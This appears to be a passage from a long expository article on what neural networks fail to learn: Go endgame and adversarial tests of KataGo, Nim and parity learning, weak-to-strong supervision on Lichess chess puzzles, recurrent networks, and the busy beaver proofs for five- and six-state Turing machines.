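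In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games from the original ring adversary, this reduced the rate of successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test used an old attack, so it does not show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. The purely convolutional network in the comparison had learned from a million human games, with no self-play. Its poor result is some evidence against Tseng and colleagues' suspicion that self-play causes the weakness. Rings may be too rare in both human and self-play games for a network to learn them well.

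### Go endings with exact labels

When KataGo loses to an adversary, it has usually made a mistake, but nobody can compute the exact game values that would identify the move. Tablebases do not help. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, points out that chess positions get simpler as pieces leave the board, but Go positions do not.

A solver can compute exact values for some Go endings, in which safe stones divide the board into small regions that cannot affect one another. It analyses each region separately and then combines the results. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used 22 such puzzles from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each puzzle and can win by half a point. They also made a version of each puzzle with clearer boundaries for the solver, and collected 126 further positions by letting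 the solver play nine of the puzzles to the end. The table shows how often KataGo chose a winning move.

| Positions | Weak network | Strong network | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 40% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified puzzles | 35.5% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfect play | 78.4% | 94.3% | 98.3% |

The last group is easier, partly because many of its positions have four to ten winning moves. When Husna and Müller increased the strong network's search from 100 to 102,400 visits, its success rate first rose and then fell. In one puzzle, the only winning move is K1, on the edge of the board. KataGo never chose it, even with more than 200,000 visits, and estimated its chance of winning at 30% to 34% when the correct figure is 100%.

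KataGo also won 109 of 120 games from winning positions against the solver, which never makes a mistake. The positions were composed puzzles with the smallest possible margin, so KataGo probably makes fewer losing mistakes in ordinary endings. But even without an adversary targeting its weaknesses, it failed to distinguish some winning moves from losing ones.

### Bouton's rule for Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

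In 1901 Charles Bouton published a rule that gives the value of every Nim position. Write the heap sizes in binary, one under another. Under each column write 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. The result is the *nim-sum*, which programmers call the exclusive-or of the heap sizes. The player to move loses if the nim-sum is 0 and wins otherwise.

Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9.

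| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nim-sum is not 0, so the player to move can win. The 8s, 2s and 1s columns each contain an odd number of 1s, so the winning move must change only those columns. Only the heap of 9 has a 1 in the 8s column. Changing its digits in those three columns turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2, so the player should take seven counters from that heap.

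The rule works because a player who faces a non-zero nim-sum can return the opponent to 0 on every turn. Some heap has a 1 in the leftmost odd column. Flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns makes the heap smaller, which is a legal move, and makes every column even. Any move the opponent then makes changes one heap, so it changes the count of 1s in at least one column by one, and the nim-sum is non-zero again. The empty board has nim-sum 0, so the opponent eventually has no counters left to take.

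### Self-play on five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained programs in the style of AlphaZero to play Nim. They used starting heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, then added heaps of 11 and 13. Like Leela, each program had a policy output and a value output, and searched 50 to 100 steps per move.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, who gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, from an *expert*, who finds a best move in every position that can arise. In a game of Nim that starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1, a champion only needs to know to take both counters from the heap of 2 on the first move, because every later move must remove a heap of 1. If some of the single counters are already gone, an expert must work out whether an odd or even number remain before deciding to take one counter or two from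 the heap of 2. KataGo is not a champion of Go by this standard, since it lost to a human even when given nine free stones.

The value network had to predict whether the player to move was winning. Zhou and Riis tested it on every position with five heaps, and on 10,000 random positions with six and with seven. The last column below, derived from Bouton's rule, gives the score for calling every position a win if all positions are equally likely.

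| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

With seven heaps, the value network did no better than a coin toss, and the policy network's first choice was right about as often as a random move. The 90% for five heaps is no better than always answering "win", because only 384 of the 3,840 positions are losses. The way self-play labels positions probably kept the networks from answering "win" everywhere. It marks the winner's turns as wins and the loser's as losses, so about half the labels are losses no matter how rare lost positions are. Many of these labels are also wrong, because a player can lose from a winning position.

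Individual positions show the difference between champion and expert. The policy network gave the winning move from the five-heap starting position a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the largest heap, which loses. The correct move is to take seven, and the search did not find it even after more than four million steps.

On six heaps, search sometimes rescued a poor first guess. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the network's four favourite moves all lost, but the search preferred the winning move after 65,536 steps. From the seven-heap start, the network rated all moves about equally and four million steps did not help. There are three winning moves: three counters from the heap of 9, seven from the 11 or eleven from the 13. (Zhou and Riis list seven from the 9 instead of three, which Bouton's rule shows to be a mistake.)

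### Separating parity from self-play

Poor results like these could come from self-play, which may visit too few positions or label them badly. They could also come from the networks' difficulty with *parity* (whether a number is odd or even), which must be checked for every column to apply Bouton's rule. Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to separate these explanations.

The first experiment replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position, and kept the rest of the five-heap training the same. The tables reached about 80% accuracy and chose the right move about twice as often as the networks. Self-play therefore produced useful information about moves that the networks did not learn. However, the tables were hardly better than the networks at judging who was winning. Tables also cannot generalise, so this method works only when training visits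 most of the positions.

In the second experiment, each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This result rules out a basic fault in the program. It is weaker evidence about parity, because "always take one" is much simpler than Bouton's rule in other ways too, such as not requiring a player to compare heaps.

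In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) trained a network on a million correctly labelled Nim examples instead of through self-play. Each example had 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. Given only the current position, the network was still poor at finding the move that restores a nim-sum of 0.

### Why half a parity rule is worth nothing

Suppose a Nim position has 100 heaps, each equally likely to hold one counter or none. The player to move wins if the number of counters is odd and loses if it is even. Someone who sees only 99 of the heaps can do no better than guess who wins, because the hidden heap is equally likely to make the total odd or even. In Go and chess, seeing most of the board helps. A chess player who is a queen ahead on the visible part of the board is probably winning, whatever is in a hidden corner.

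A learner with an incomplete rule does no better than someone with an incomplete view of the heaps. Let sᵢ be +1 if heap i is empty and −1 if it holds a counter. The product s₁s₂…s₁₀₀ is then −1 for a win and +1 for a loss. Suppose the learner's rule multiplies only some of these numbers. Multiplying the rule's answer by the correct one cancels the shared numbers and leaves the product of the missing ones, which averages 0 over all positions. The rule is therefore right for exactly half of the positions, whether it leaves out one heap or 99.

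Neural networks usually learn by *gradient descent*, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the average error. With parity, a rule that includes nearly all the relevant bits has the same error as one that includes only a few, so the error gives almost no indication of which adjustments to make.

This argument depends on how the examples are chosen. If each heap were empty 90% of the time, someone who saw 99 heaps could guess the result with 90% accuracy, and rules that used fewer heaps would still do better than chance. Self-play does not choose positions evenly, so it might have made parity easier to learn. But it also produces wrong labels. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier experiments, in which a network trained with a modest share of wrong labels could only guess the parity of moderately long strings.

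### Computing parity one step at a time

Parity is very easy to compute in steps. The answer starts as "even" and switches between "even" and "odd" with each counter. It might seem that the networks failed only because they had to answer all at once.

Riis proves a version of this claim for a restricted type of network. These networks have a fixed number of layers, and each unit switches on after a bounded amount of evidence, however large the board. They can compute only what circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates can compute, and such circuits cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. A network can compute parity if it updates a running nim-sum as it reads each heap. A network with a fixed number of layers can also compute it if its units can count how many inputs are on, so the theorem does not explain why ordinary networks fail.

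The programs in *Impartial Games* could already work in steps because they used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Zhou and Riis chose it because it can in principle compute parity exactly. Its failure suggests that when training labels only the final answer, a network can fail to learn a procedure that it is able to carry out.

Labels for the intermediate steps should make the task much easier. If the trainer also supplies the running total after each heap, the learner only has to discover how two binary digits combine in each of four cases. But someone must already know that the running total is what to label.

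Riis also supplied the missing information by showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. If the previous nim-sum was 0, the network can find a winning reply from the change in a single heap, without computing the nim-sum of the whole board. In the 20-heap experiment, the network given both positions learned to do this.

Showing the program earlier positions did not work for every game. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tried it with Chomp, in which players bite pieces out of a rectangular grid and try to avoid the last square, but it did not produce perfect play. Adding correct moves from an exact solver to the training helped much more, and on a 10×11 grid the program then played whole games without a mistake. In Connect Four, adding solver moves delayed the first mistake but did not eliminate mistakes. The first player can force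 a win by starting in the centre column, but in one recorded game a program trained without solver moves started two columns away, which loses against perfect play.

### Hard to decide and hard to learn

How hard a concept is to decide depends on the best possible procedure for deciding it, but how hard it is to learn also depends on the learner, the examples and the labels. Someone who reads Bouton's rule for Nim needs no examples. A learner that assumes the answer is the parity of some unknown subset of 100 digits can identify the subset by solving linear equations, using little more than 100 varied, correctly labelled examples. A network trained by gradient descent without this assumption may fail even with a million examples.

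No feasible procedure decides Go positions on large boards, but partial knowledge is still useful. A program that recognizes a few common shapes wins more games than one that recognizes none, so self-play can reward each small improvement. In Nim, by contrast, a rule that ignores one heap may be worthless.

The experiments do not measure how much easier Go is to learn than Nim. KataGo's training used over 15,000 GPU-days, far more than the Nim programs had. Researchers also judge KataGo mainly by its results against other players, but they tested the Nim programs against exact labels, which is a stricter test. On the original Go puzzles with exact labels, KataGo's strong network missed the winning move about 40% of the time without search.

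## Chess puzzles in weak-to-strong experiments

KataGo and the Nim programs learned from their own games. Researchers can also train a chess model on labels from a weaker model, or from an engine limited to a fraction of a second of search, and test whether it becomes stronger than the source of its labels. Chess puzzles are a convenient test because they are free and plentiful, and each has an answer and a difficulty rating.

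### Where the puzzles come from

The puzzles in these experiments come from Lichess. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) reports that the site ran Stockfish on 200 million of its users' games, searching about 40 million positions at a time, and kept positions with a unique best sequence of moves. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) adds that any move other than the solution must make the solver's position considerably worse. Checkmate is the exception, since any mating move counts as correct.

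Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the user and the puzzle. A puzzle gains rating points when a user fails to solve it and loses points when a user succeeds.

### A weaker model as the teacher

Burns and colleagues used the puzzles to test weak-to-strong supervision with language models from the GPT-4 family. Each model received, as text, the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and had to write the next move. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the first move of the solution.

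The researchers trained each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles with correct labels and had it label another 50,000 for the student. They then tested the student on 5,000 more. The largest student was GPT-4, and the supervisors had used between roughly a ten-millionth and a tenth of its training computation.

When the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, PGR could exceed 0.4. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to 0, and larger students scored barely higher than smaller ones. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, but on language tasks it rose.

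Small gaps worked better than large ones, so the team tried *bootstrapping*, which crosses a large gap in several small steps. The weakest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels new puzzles for the next, through two intermediate sizes up to the final student. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept improving with student size. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and didn't help predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

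Burns and colleagues also tested the models before any puzzle training and found that training on a much weaker supervisor's labels sometimes lowered a student's score. PGR does not show this drop because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before training.

### What the student already knew

Burns and colleagues use the term *pretraining leakage* for human work in a model's original training text that may make a skill easier to draw out. GPT-4's original training text included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. Players of that strength don't always choose the best move, but they find many puzzle solutions, so their games probably contain a lot of relevant evidence.

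Weak supervision can work without this kind of leakage, at least for images. In another experiment by the same team, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy labelled photographs for a newer network that had learned only from unlabelled images. Trained on those labels, the newer network reached 64.2%. Its strong ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was 0.42.

Two later studies suggest that prior exposure matters in chess. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models play decently in positions like those they probably saw in training, but their skill carries over poorly to other positions. In *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a small model that can only solve chess puzzles beat recent open chess-trained language models on beginner puzzles. A good puzzle score is therefore weak evidence that a model understands chess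 more generally.

Burns and colleagues also caution that human supervisors may be easier to imitate than small models, a problem they call *imitation saliency*. If a 1200-rated player labelled the puzzles, a model that had read many amateur games might learn to answer like a 1200-rated player. When small language models supervised the chess puzzles, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller students did.

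### Training only on easy puzzles

Weak labels are wrong more often on hard puzzles, so training on them combines two problems, wrong answers and a lack of useful hard examples. Burns and colleagues separated these problems by training models only on easy puzzles with correct labels. They tried upper rating limits from 800 to 1300, with 25,000 puzzles for the lowest limit and 50,000 for each of the others. They counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard.

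Models trained on correctly labeled easy puzzles generally beat untrained ones on the full range of test puzzles, even when the training puzzles were rated no higher than 800. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, however, the trained models did about as well as untrained ones or slightly worse, so the overall gain came from easy and medium puzzles.

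The puzzle ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty for the models. They reflect how hard people find the whole solution, but the models had to find only the first move, and a puzzle that is easy for people may be hard for a model.

The team found a similar but milder effect on language tasks, where they rated each example's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently got it right. Including harder training examples generally improved accuracy, with all labels correct and the number of examples held constant. Large models trained only on easy examples still often did well.

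### Giving a network more time

Someone who can solve small mazes can solve a larger one by spending more time on it. An ordinary neural network can't spend more time on a harder problem, because it has a fixed number of layers. Schwarzschild and colleagues used *recurrent* networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and can do so more times in testing than in training.

These networks were trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 harder ones. On unseen easy puzzles, the recurrent networks scored 92% and ordinary networks 84%. The recurrent networks also did better on harder puzzles and improved further with extra rounds, but only modestly.

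Extra rounds helped much more on mazes. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved about half of 13×13 mazes, and more than 70% with five extra rounds. The networks also learned to compute running parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even at each digit of a string. After training on 32-digit strings, they solved over 90% of somewhat longer ones when given enough rounds. The Nim programs had failed at parity, but these networks were given the correct parity at every digit during training.

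Running the networks for too long made their answers worse. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this *overthinking* and introduces two changes to prevent it. The network receives the original problem again in every round, so the problem is always available to it. During training, the network also starts from its own unfinished work after a random number of rounds and has to improve it, which makes it less likely to learn steps that work only in a particular round.

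With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes, and networks trained on 32-digit strings computed running parity for 97% of 512-digit strings. The earlier design failed on every maze and string of these larger sizes. The improvement in chess was much smaller. The table shows accuracy on the 100,000 puzzles just above the training range.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
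| Ordinary network | 61.2% |
| Recurrent network, earlier design | 78.8% |
| Recurrent network with both changes | 82.7% |

The best design scored 94.2% on new puzzles within the training range, so even a small step up in difficulty lowered its accuracy by more than 11 points. The changes stopped extra rounds from reducing accuracy, but accuracy on much harder puzzles seemed to reach a ceiling. Bansal and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

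One plausible cause is that mazes and running parity have short, exact procedures that work at every size, so a network that has learned one needs only more rounds to solve a larger problem. Nobody knows a similar procedure for chess. Memory may matter too. These networks get more working memory on a larger maze, but a chessboard always has 64 squares, so a harder puzzle may require keeping track of more continuations in the same amount of memory.

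### Choosing which labels to trust

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher model's internal activity whether the teacher's answer was correct. They then trained students only on the answers the network predicted were most likely to be correct. On Lichess puzzles, about 95% of the selected answers matched the official solution.

The table compares students trained on equal numbers of randomly chosen teacher labels, selected teacher labels, and official solutions. The teacher is the smallest model in each family, and it solved 6.9% of test puzzles for Qwen3 and 28.5% for OLMo2.

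| Student (billions of parameters) | Random teacher labels | Selected teacher labels | Official solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2, 7 | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% |
| OLMo2, 13 | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The largest Qwen3 student trained on selected labels beat the same model trained on official solutions, so its PGR was 1.13. The largest OLMo2 student had a PGR of 0.5. Bootstrapping through intermediate Qwen3 models raised the largest student's score from 44.1% to 48.2% with selection, and from 38.1% to 39.1% without it.

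The Qwen3 student passed its supposed ceiling mostly because of the choice of puzzles, rather than better labels. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, the student still scored 43.6%. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but choosing random puzzles with the same range of difficulty lowered the largest student's score to 35.9%. A strong ceiling is the result of training on one particular sample of correct labels, so a student trained on a better sample can exceed it.

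The method also uses more supervision than the weak teacher provides. For chess, the selecting network learned from correct labels on other puzzles in the same collection. It would be harder to build for a task where nobody has reliable labels, and it worked less well when the form of the task changed.

The same study includes an experiment on mathematics problems with exact answers. A teacher that scored 4.3% on AIME, a school mathematics competition, helped raise an 8-billion-parameter student from 18.9% to 26.6%. Training the student on correct answers raised it to 27.4%. The PGR formula would give this student 0.63 before it had learned anything from the teacher, because it already scored much higher than the teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the student's own starting score, and on that measure the selected labels recovered 91% of the possible gain.

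### Learning from 50 milliseconds of Stockfish

The labeller can also be a strong engine with very little time. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion labels, each an estimated chance of winning, which would have taken about 24 years to compute without parallel processing. The team trained networks to predict these estimates and had them play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching ahead.

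| Player | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 88.9% | 2025 |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 99.8% | 2711 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 100% | 2935 |

A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the largest network did not succeed by memorizing them. It also reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

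Even so, it remained much weaker than the engine that labelled its training data. Burns and colleagues' student models often beat their supervisors, but they already knew some chess, while this network had to learn everything from Stockfish's estimates. A network can also beat its teachers without prior knowledge. Mészáros and colleagues cite one that played better than any of the people whose games it had learned from, partly because their individual mistakes averaged out. A single engine's errors are probably more consistent, so averaging would help less.

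The labels also caused a weakness in the network's play. Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced mate the same label, a 100% chance of winning, so the labels did not distinguish mate in three from mate in five. The network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game, and could draw or even lose. Fixing this would require labels for the distance to mate, which some tablebases store. Exact game values would not be enough, because both moves win.

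### Unfamiliar positions

Mészáros and colleagues trained a network of the same size on the same collection of positions to predict Stockfish's preferred move. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens. They then tested the network on these kinds of positions and on stranger ones.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
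|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Rooks and up to 15 knights against a bare king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned to apply the rules to boards unlike any in its training data. Its agreement with Stockfish fell much further than its ability to follow the rules. A short, fixed procedure can check whether a move is legal, but whether it is the best move depends on everything that might follow.

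The last column exaggerates the network's failures, though. Starting positions have many good moves, and the network chose one of Stockfish's top ten in 88.8% of the shuffled ones. With several rooks and many knights against a bare king, most moves probably win. A different winning move would count as a failure in the table, even though it would not change the game value.

Whole games give better evidence that strategy transferred less well than the rules. In tournaments against five deliberately weakened engines, the network finished third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network had never trained for that goal, but it won 76 of its 250 Horde games as Black.

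### What a puzzle label records

A puzzle's label is the move that Stockfish preferred after a limited search. In many puzzles, that move can also be proved correct. If it forces checkmate in a few moves, anyone can verify this by checking every defence. In other puzzles, the solution wins a piece, and the label depends on the engine's judgement that this is enough to win the game.

A label can also be too narrow, since two moves may both win but an exact-match test accepts only one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish to check selected teacher moves that differed from the official solution. Stockfish often rated the teacher's move higher, and 66.1% of these moves led to a winning mate, so some of the teacher's apparent errors were correct answers.

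The selection of puzzles limits the results more than occasional bad labels do. Lichess keeps a position only if Stockfish finds one move clearly better than the rest. This leaves out positions with several good moves and positions that the engine cannot settle. It also gives the solver a hint, missing in a real game, that there is a decisive move to find. A model could do well by learning what decisive moves look like, even if it cannot determine who is winning in a quiet position.

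For the same reason, puzzles rated as hard are hard only for people. The test set used by Ruoss and colleagues included puzzles rated up to 2867, yet Stockfish solved 99.8% of the whole set with 50 milliseconds per legal move. Experiments that train on easy puzzles and test on hard ones therefore measure progress on problems that an existing engine solves almost instantly. They do not test whether a model can solve problems that its best available labeller cannot.

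Tablebases would allow a cleaner version of the experiment. Researchers could train a model on endings with short forced wins and test it on longer ones, counting every move that preserves the game value as correct. Difficulty would then depend on the game itself rather than on how often people fail, and every label would be exact.

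## Halting for five-state Turing machines, and the six-state machines that resist

For every Turing machine with two symbols and at most five states, researchers have proved whether it halts when it starts on an empty tape. With six states, hundreds of machines are still undecided, and whether some of them halt depends on arithmetic problems that nobody knows how to solve.

### A machine in a table

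A *Turing machine* works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A head sits over one cell, and the machine is always in one of a fixed number of *states*. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Here is a complete machine with two states.

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
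| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

It starts in state A on a tape of 0s and halts on its sixth step.

| Step | State | Symbol read | 1s on the tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 111 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1111 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1111 (halts) |

Brubaker explains in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* that such a table, with enough states, can do anything an ordinary computer program can do. So results about programs in general also apply to Turing machines.

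### Turing's diagonal argument

Suppose someone had a program H that always stops and correctly answers whether any program p halts on any input x. They could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and does the following:

1. Use H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers "halts", loop forever.
3. If H answers "runs forever", stop.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H's output is "halts" and stops if H's output is "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

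The name "diagonal" comes from a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text used as input. The diagonal entries show what each program does when run on its own text. D does the opposite of each program at that entry, so D cannot be in any row, which contradicts the fact that D is a program and must have a row.

The argument also lets anyone who has the code of a proposed H that always answers, even a trained network, write a D that H gets wrong. But D contains all of H, so it is longer than H. A procedure that only has to handle five-state machines can be correct, because the D built from it has far more than five states.

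Halting is semi-decidable because running a program that halts eventually shows that it halts. No similar method can confirm that a program runs forever for every program that does. If one existed, we could decide halting by alternating between steps of the program and steps of that method until either the program halted or the method confirmed that it never would.

The halting problem is just as hard when every machine starts on a blank tape, because for any program and input, one can build a machine that writes the input on the tape and then runs the program.

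### Busy beaver numbers

In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced the *busy beaver number* BB(n), the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take from a blank tape before halting. The machine above reaches this maximum for two states, so BB(2) = 6. The other values up to four states are BB(1) = 1, BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107.

Anyone who knows BB(n) can decide halting for every n-state machine, because a machine that has not halted after BB(n) steps never will. An algorithm that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore decide halting in general, so no such algorithm exists. Any number larger than BB(n) would also work as a time limit, so BB(n) eventually exceeds every function that a program can compute.

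Proving the value of BB(n) requires showing that every n-state machine either halts within the stated number of steps or runs forever.

### Sorting 181 million machines

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody knew whether another five-state machine ran longer before halting. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the maximum number of steps for four states, predicted that nobody would ever prove that 47,176,870 was the maximum for five.

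Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They belong to bbchallenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most contributors had no academic post, and some are anonymous.

There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table, but most differ only in entries the machine never uses. The collaboration began by running a machine with an empty table. Whenever a machine reached a missing entry, the collaboration made one copy for each way to fill it in, skipping copies that only renamed the states or swapped left and right at the start. This left 181,385,789 machines.

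They then ran programs called *deciders* on each machine. A decider always stops but may answer "unknown", in which case the machine goes to the next decider. The table shows approximately how many machines each method settled.

| Method | Run forever | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Finite-automaton invariants | 6,011,742 | 0 |
| Invariants with a weighted automaton | 17 | 0 |
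| Running for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Showing that a machine matches one already settled | 24 | 0 |

In the simplest kind of loop, a machine returns to an earlier configuration, with the same tape, head position and state, and must then repeat everything it did since. A machine can also repeat itself while moving along the tape. For example, a machine with the rule "in state A, reading 0, write 0, move right and stay in A" moves right forever if it enters state A with only 0s under the head and to its right.

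The loop decider records the state and the symbol read at each step, and looks for a sequence that occurs twice in a row. If the head started both occurrences in the same place, the machine is in a simple loop. If the head was instead at a new place but at the same end of the visited tape both times, the machine is repeating the same steps further along the tape.

Other machines never repeat in either way. This three-state example sweeps back and forth over a growing block of 1s, so each sweep is longer than the last.

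| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, go to B | write 1, move right, go to A |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move left, go to B |
| C | halt | write 1, move right, go to A |

We can prove that the machine never halts by using an *invariant*, a description that stays true at every step. After the first step, the 1s form one unbroken block. In state A, the head is on the block or on the first 0 to its right. In state B, it is on the block or on the first 0 to its left. In state C, it is on the block. Each rule preserves this description. For example, if the machine is in state B on the 0 to the left of the block, it writes a 1, which extends the block, and moves right onto the block in state C. The machine can halt only by reading a 0 in state C, so it never halts.

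A decider needs to find such descriptions automatically. Blanchard and colleagues used *finite automata*, simple devices that read a string of symbols from one end to the other with a fixed amount of memory. An automaton describes a set of configurations, and the machine runs forever if that set meets three conditions:

- It contains the starting configuration.
- Every step from a configuration in the set leads to another one in the set.
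- No configuration in the set halts.

The set may contain configurations that the machine never reaches, which makes a simple description possible. Finding a suitable automaton can take a long search, but checking one is quick, so the automaton serves as a certificate of non-halting. For 40 of the machines, the final proof includes the automaton and only checks it.

### Thirteen individual proofs and a computer check

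The deciders left thirteen machines unsettled. Georgi Georgiev, who writes as Skelet and whose 2003 program failed to settle 43 five-state machines, already knew all thirteen. Skelet #1 goes into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could find the loop by running the machine one step at a time. The proof for Skelet #17 is almost 7,000 lines long.

In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor, mxdys, released a complete proof in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a *proof assistant* that checks every logical step by computer. The proof confirms that BB(5) = 47,176,870. In about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores, Coq generates the list of machines, runs the deciders and checks the proof that the deciders are correct. A reader who trusts Coq needs to examine only a 121-line file with the definitions and the theorem.

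Earlier attempts were much harder to trust. Brady's 1983 proof for four states relied partly on his own inspection of long printouts, though the new proof confirms his value. Georgiev's program had about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the five-state proof into Lean, another proof assistant, for all but two machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the collaboration's monthly newsletter, reports that the last of the two was translated on 25 July.

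### Six states

The record six-state machine, which mxdys found in June 2025, halts after far too many steps to simulate directly. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound using towers of 10s, in which each 10 is the exponent of the one below. If a is the value of a tower of eight 10s, and b is the value of a tower of a 10s, then the machine runs for more steps than the value of a tower of b 10s.

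No computer could run this machine step by step until it halts. Researchers know that it halts because they proved rules that each summarize a huge number of steps, and then applied them. Every five-state machine that halts could be shown to do so by running it, but for some six-state machines, showing this requires a mathematical argument.

The six-state list has about 33 billion machines after the same removal of duplicates. On 30 October 2026, 608 remained unsettled, counting machines as one when settling either would settle the other. Counted individually, there were 1,303.

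### Antihydra

One of the unsettled machines is Antihydra, which mxdys singled out in June 2024. Its tape soon holds two blocks of 1s with a 0 between them. The first block acts as a counter, and the second stores a number. Another contributor, Racheline, worked out exact rules for how the blocks change, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a proof of them. After a small shift in the stored number, the rules are:

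1. Start with the number x = 8 and the counter c = 0.
2. If x is even, add 2 to c. If x is odd, subtract 1 from c.
3. If c is −1, halt.
4. Otherwise, add half of x to x, rounding the half down, and go back to rule 2.

The first ten rounds are:

| Number x | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter c afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

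Antihydra halts exactly when it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The process resembles the *Collatz problem*, in which one halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Mathematicians believe that repeating these steps always leads to 1, but have not proved it.

If the numbers were even or odd at random, like fair coin flips, the counter would rise by half a point per round on average. Researchers have simulated 2³⁸ rounds, about 275 billion, and the counter now exceeds 2³⁷. Under the coin-flip assumption, the chance that it ever falls to −1 is below 1 in 10 to the power 28 billion.

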